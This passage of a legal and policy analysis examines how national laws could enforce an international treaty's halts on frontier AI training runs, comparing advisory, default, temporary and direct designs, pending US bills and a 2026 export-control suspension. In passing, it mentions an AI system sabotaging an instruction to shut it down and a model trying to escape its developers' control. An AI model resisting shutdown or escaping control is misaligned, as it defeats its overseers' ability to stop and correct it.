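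These objections do not depend on who sets the limit of 10²³, and would also apply if Congress had set it. Domestic rules on AI already face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose parameters anyone can download.

### The same cut in Germany and the United Kingdom

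Germany and the United Kingdom would have no seat on the Executive Council at first and no veto. The council could invite them to join its discussions, but not to vote. A company in Munich or London would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector before starting a monitored run, but the draft does not require approval from a German or British inspector. The company would therefore depend on two foreign governments, one more than a company in California would.

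If a German company's training run had reached 5 × 10²³ FLOP on day 0, Germany would have to stop it. On day 30, the United States and China would decide whether to keep the lower limit, and Germany could only try to persuade them. The Federal Constitutional Court had a similar concern about CETA's joint committee, and Germany addressed it by obtaining what amounted to a veto. The draft would need a substantial change to give Germany the same protection.

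The dispute would probably begin years before day 0. Any German voter could challenge the agreement before ratification by claiming that it took so much power from the Bundestag that her right to elect it lost its substance. The government could reply that the Basic Law allows transfers of power to international organizations and that training limits cover a narrow field. That argument is reasonable for the limit of 10²⁴, which the Bundestag would have approved. It is weaker for later changes to the limit, and weaker still for the inspectors, who would represent two foreign states rather than an organization to which Germany belonged. The Federal Constitutional Court would probably demand more German control over the changes and inspections, but it has never decided the minimum that the Basic Law requires.

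The answer is clearer in the United Kingdom because there is precedent. Parliament could pass a statute making every new limit immediately binding on British companies, as it did with new names on UN sanctions lists, and no court could strike the statute down. A London company would have to stop training on day 0. It could ask a judge to decide whether ministers had stayed within their powers, but not to overturn the Director-General's decision.

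*Ahmed* would matter if ministers relied on a general power to do whatever was "necessary or expedient". It is unclear whether judges would protect a company's freedom to train a model as strongly as they protected Hani Youssef's access to money for his family. A pause order against one company, based on evidence that the technical body kept secret, would resemble *Ahmed* more closely than a new limit that applied to everyone.

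The accountability objection would be much stronger in Britain than the legal one. British voters could punish the government that joined the agreement, but no British minister would have voted for or against the cut. Many other countries would be in the same position. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN in September, Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Under the draft, the two leading AI powers would control access for everyone else.

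### The same cut in China

China would have the same seat and veto as the United States, and would have agreed to the Director-General's appointment. If a company in Shenzhen had reached 5 × 10²³ on day 0, the agreement would require the government to stop it. Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law covers Security Council sanctions, so officials would need another legal basis for the order, such as a new law or regulation for AI training.

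Under China's existing constitutional rules, courts cannot strike down statutes, so the company would have no realistic way to raise the lawmaking objection. The government's response is uncertain. It could argue for an immediate veto, withhold its approval on day 30, or cite Article 31 of the same law, which forbids applying a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty or security. Or it might comply quickly, because it would not have to defend the halt in court.

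Other countries would want proof that the training run had stopped. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI. Under the draft, inspectors with continuing access to the chips would provide much of that proof. An American official in a Shenzhen data center would have the power to refuse a Chinese company's next run, and China's leaders would have to decide before signing whether they could accept that.

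## How could a halt law be written to meet the objections, and at what cost in speed?

The Director-General's cuts and the inspectors' refusals are hard to defend in an American court mainly because no American official has to agree to them. Congress could require an official's agreement in several ways, and its choice would affect how soon a company had to stop training. The table lists the designs from safest in court to fastest.

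| Design | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Advisory | "The secretary may halt a training run after considering the body's advice." |
| Default | "Training shall stop 48 hours after the body's finding unless the secretary rejects the finding in writing." |
| Temporary | "The body's halt order has the force of law for 30 days, and longer only if Congress so provides." |
| Direct | "No person may train a model in violation of the body's halt order." |

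### Advice to an American official

Under the advisory design, the international body's finding has no legal force in the United States, so its members do not need a constitutional appointment. The decision belongs to the secretary of commerce, whom the Senate has confirmed and the president can dismiss, so voters know whom to blame. Congress would still have to give the secretary enough guidance. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas might object that no cabinet member should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but they could object to a purely domestic law on the same ground.

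*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would grant most of the necessary power. The secretary could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order would take effect when the company received it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed them on a fresh finding. Private auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

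Congress could add an international body to those who report such risks and set a much shorter deadline. But the bill would fit the draft agreement on superintelligence poorly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the agreement's threshold for a ban. Officials could raise that figure by rule but apparently not lower it. Each order must name the developer and the model, so halting a whole class of runs would take many orders. The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a later halt law would have to amend it. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

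Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is less suitable. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to turn it off. It also applies to companies that already sell access to their systems, and the measures it lists concern systems in use, not training runs.

### Could the powers the government used in 2026 serve instead?

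The US government suspended two AI models in June 2026 without either bill. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models or to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented.

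Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everyone that evening. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

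The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to companies that export chip technology to China. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

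It is doubtful that this authority covered what the department did. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's code or weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

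The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

Even if the order was lawful, the same power could not halt a training run in California, because a company that trains a model with American staff on American chips exports nothing. The department could probably stop foreign employees from handling the weights, since that looks like a release of technology, but their colleagues could continue the run. Export controls might help carry out an agreement not to share dangerous models across borders.

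The government's framework for new models is no more useful as a domestic step. Executive Order 14409 (2026), which President Trump signed ten days before the suspension, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. It says the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

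The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that developers no longer have a real choice. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly after the administration reportedly gave approval in July. This is good evidence that pressure works. But a company that ignored the request would have broken no law, so other countries could not rely on the framework to stop American training. They could not even read the framework, because the government had still not published it as of mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

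The United States would therefore need a new statute for any of the four designs.

### A halt unless the official refuses

Under the default design, the secretary has 48 hours to accept or reject the body's finding. If she does nothing, training must stop. Congress would write the terms of the halt into the statute, including which runs it covers and how long it lasts, so the body would decide only whether the conditions for a halt exist. This resembles the tobacco law in *Currin v. Wallace*, under which growers decided whether a rule that Congress had written would apply to them.

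The secretary's power to reject the finding also answers much of the Appointments Clause objection, as the health secretary's similar power did in *Braidwood*.

Letting a halt begin by default, without the secretary's explicit approval, is the weak point. The health secretary had at least a year to act, while 48 hours may not give a real opportunity to review technical evidence from abroad. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted approval by silence partly because the agency had already examined the figures. A challenger would argue that a secretary who never looked at the evidence had decided nothing. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting a default halt to one week and requiring the secretary's signature to continue it.

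A written rejection would also be politically difficult. If the secretary takes no action on an advisory finding, few people may notice. Under the default design, she has to sign a decision to let the training continue, and Americans and other governments can hold her responsible for it.

### A temporary order and the vote in Congress

Under the temporary design, the body's halt order binds American companies at once but expires unless Congress votes to extend it. *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a procedure called the legislative veto, limits how Congress may arrange that vote.

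Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya, held a British passport and had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge, using power that Congress had given the attorney general, suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress cancel such a suspension. On 16 December 1975, three days before the deadline for doing so, the House of Representatives canceled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. The House held no debate or recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution.

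The justices held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote overruled the attorney general and required him to deport Chadha. Making law also requires the Senate's agreement and the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against a legislative veto that required votes of both houses but bypassed the president.

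Under *Chadha*, a halt law could not let the House, the Senate or the two together cancel a halt order by resolution. Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill, which the president could veto. But Congress may set an expiry date when it creates a power, and the opinion accepted time limits and reporting requirements as lawful ways to control the executive. The 150-day tariff surcharge, for example, ends unless Congress passes a law to extend it.

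If a halt order expires on day 30, either house of Congress can end it by refusing to pass an extension, even though *Chadha* bars a single house from ending it by vote. The president can also end it by vetoing the extension, unless Congress overrides him. An expiry date therefore removes the barrier to repeal that worried Gorsuch, but the House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree for a halt to continue past that date.

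Congress would also have to be able to vote in time. It can act quickly in a crisis, and it authorized the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a minority in the Senate can usually delay a bill, so the statute should limit debate. Congress could manage a few halts in a decade, but not monthly adjustments to training limits. From 1948, the attorney general could not cancel a deportation unless both houses approved, and within a year a House committee called the system unworkable because it had thousands of cases to consider.

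#### The British version

The United Kingdom can use a simpler procedure, because its Parliament can make a minister's order depend on a resolution of both houses, without the monarch's assent. Under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, a minister can make urgent regulations that take effect immediately and lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses approve them. England's first coronavirus lockdown began under such regulations on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, 39 days later. Under the stricter Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse unless both houses approve them within seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament.

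In both cases a British minister makes the original order. Under the temporary design, the international body makes it, so the American objections about lawmaking and appointments remain for the first 30 days. Approval from Congress on day 30 would make the rest of the halt lawful, but the body would still have had no American superior when it made the order. A court might be more tolerant because the order was brief, though no precedent supports this. Either way, the company would have lost a month of training.

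### An order with no domestic step

The direct design is the unmodified halt statute, so it leaves every objection in place. The uncertain predictions about the Director-General's cut apply to it in full. An official who opposed the order could not lawfully cancel it, and Congress could end the order only by repealing the statute or writing an exception.

Its advantages are speed and certainty about what companies must do. For the first month, though, it is no faster than the temporary design.

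### A halt within 72 hours

Suppose the body finds at noon on a Monday that training above a certain size has become dangerous, and wants every company to stop by noon on Thursday. The treaty and the American statute are already in force. The body shares its evidence immediately, American specialists take 24 hours to check it, and the secretary takes another 12 to decide. Her staff need 4 hours to write and deliver an order. Where no American decision is needed, officials need 2 hours to notify the companies. Each company takes 4 hours to save its work and shut down the run.

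| Design | Legal duty begins | Training has stopped | What could prevent or end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Hour 40, if the secretary agrees | Hour 44 | The secretary refuses or does not decide. |
| Default | Hour 40 if she agrees, or hour 48 if she does nothing | Hour 44 or 52 | The secretary rejects the finding in writing. |
| Temporary | Hour 2 | Hour 6 | Congress does not extend the order by day 30. |
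| Direct | Hour 2 | Hour 6 | The body lifts the order, or Congress changes the law. |

A court could also block a halt under any of the designs.

All four can meet the 72-hour target. But if the specialists need 60 hours instead of 24, the advisory order arrives at hour 76 and misses the target, while the default halt still begins at hour 48.

When the secretary is silent, the direct design stops training about two days sooner than the default design. For the California company's run, two more days would add 2 × 10²² operations to the 5 × 10²³ already done, or 4 percent. If the danger grows with the total amount of training, that increase is a small drawback compared with the benefit of a much stronger position in court. But two days could matter a great deal if a model is already trying to escape its developers' control. For that case, Congress could let an American duty officer order a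 shorter stop on the spot. The June suspension suggests that the government can deliver such an order within hours when it wants to.

Legal risk can also delay a halt. A company facing a direct order could take a serious constitutional argument to a judge that week, and if the judge blocked the order on Wednesday, training could resume before the Thursday deadline. If the secretary had signed the order, the company would mostly have to dispute the evidence instead.

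### Clauses that would help in court

A precise trigger would strengthen every design by leaving the international body less to decide. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favor limits on the number of operations because officials can measure them objectively. They suggest lowering the limit as algorithms improve, when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models needed.

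Congress could write that method into the statute. If a level of performance that once took 10²⁴ operations now takes 4 × 10²³, the limit would fall to 4 × 10²³. The body would then be taking a measurement rather than choosing a limit, which is easier to defend. But a formula covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. Al Ramiah and colleagues also warn that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise enough to require a large safety margin.

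A national veto is more useful in the treaty than in the statute. If the American delegate blocks a halt inside the body, no obligation arises and the United States has not breached the treaty. If the secretary rejects a binding halt two days after the body adopts it, American companies can also continue, but the country is in breach. Other governments would also learn of a veto at once, before their own companies had stopped. But a veto blocks the halt for everyone, whereas a domestic refusal might leave it in force elsewhere.

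Quick judicial review would help answer claims that a company had no fair hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could ask for an expedited hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a single federal court in Washington. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. Both bills would prevent judges around the country from issuing conflicting rulings. A halt law should also let judges see the international body's evidence in private, which the European judges in *Kadi* could not do.

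Congress could try to get the main constitutional question settled before any emergency. Its 2002 campaign finance law sent challenges to a special three-judge court, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, which ruled about 20 months after the president signed the law. To sue before the first halt, a company would need an injury, perhaps the cost of installing required shutdown equipment.

An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken halt, although companies may just wait for it. The Atlantic Council article proposes that emergency orders against AI models expire after 30 days unless the government has new evidence, and that Congress receive the written finding within 48 hours. The 30-day limit would not have affected the order on Fable 5, which lasted 19 days, but early notice to Congress might have, because the government negotiated the end of that suspension in private.

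Congress should also decide what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. A standard severability clause keeps the rest in force, which can leave Congress with a law it would not have passed. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's veto but left the attorney general with the power the veto was meant to control. If a court removed the secretary's right of rejection from the default design, a standard clause could leave the direct design in force.

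A better clause would name the design that takes effect if a court rejects the original. The direct design could be replaced by the default design, and then by the advisory one if a court rejected that too, much as the trade-panel statute substitutes the president's acceptance for automatic effect. The president should have to accept each halt separately, not all of them in advance as with the trade panels.

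### What a right to refuse costs

The safeguards that help a halt law survive in an American court also give the United States more chances to refuse a halt. Other governments will notice this when they decide whether to stop their own companies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compared with carrying on, China gains 6 units by stopping if the United States stops too, and loses 8 if the United States does not. Stopping is then worthwhile on average only if China thinks the chance of an American halt is above 8 in 14, or about 57 percent. An American halt could fail at three points: the secretary's decision, a court challenge and the vote in Congress. If the risk at each is 10 percent, the halt survives all three 73 percent of the time, and China should stop. If the risk at each is 20 percent, the halt survives only 51 percent of the time, and China should carry on. Safeguards can therefore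 make the American promise unreliable when combined, even if each seems modest.

Removing the safeguards would still not make the promise fully reliable, because a president can decline to enforce a direct order and Congress can repeal the statute. If foreign governments thought a court had a 40 percent chance of blocking a direct order, they would trust it less than a halt with three separate 10 percent risks of failure. The Senate's rejection of the League of Nations suggests that a treaty that allows no refusal may also never win approval.

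The treaty could make it less risky to trust a country that might refuse to halt. It could provide that a halt ends for everyone at hour 72 unless inspectors have confirmed that every major AI power has stopped. China would then risk losing three days rather than its position in the industry. If that reduced China's loss from stopping alone to 1 unit instead of 8, China would gain on average by halting whenever the chance of an American halt was above 1 in 7. The IEA's members chose the opposite rule for oil, under which emergency measures stand unless a large majority votes to stop them.

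This solution has a serious flaw, because any major power could end the halt for all the others by failing to stop its own companies for three days. The government most likely to do so is the one whose companies are closest to building the dangerous system.
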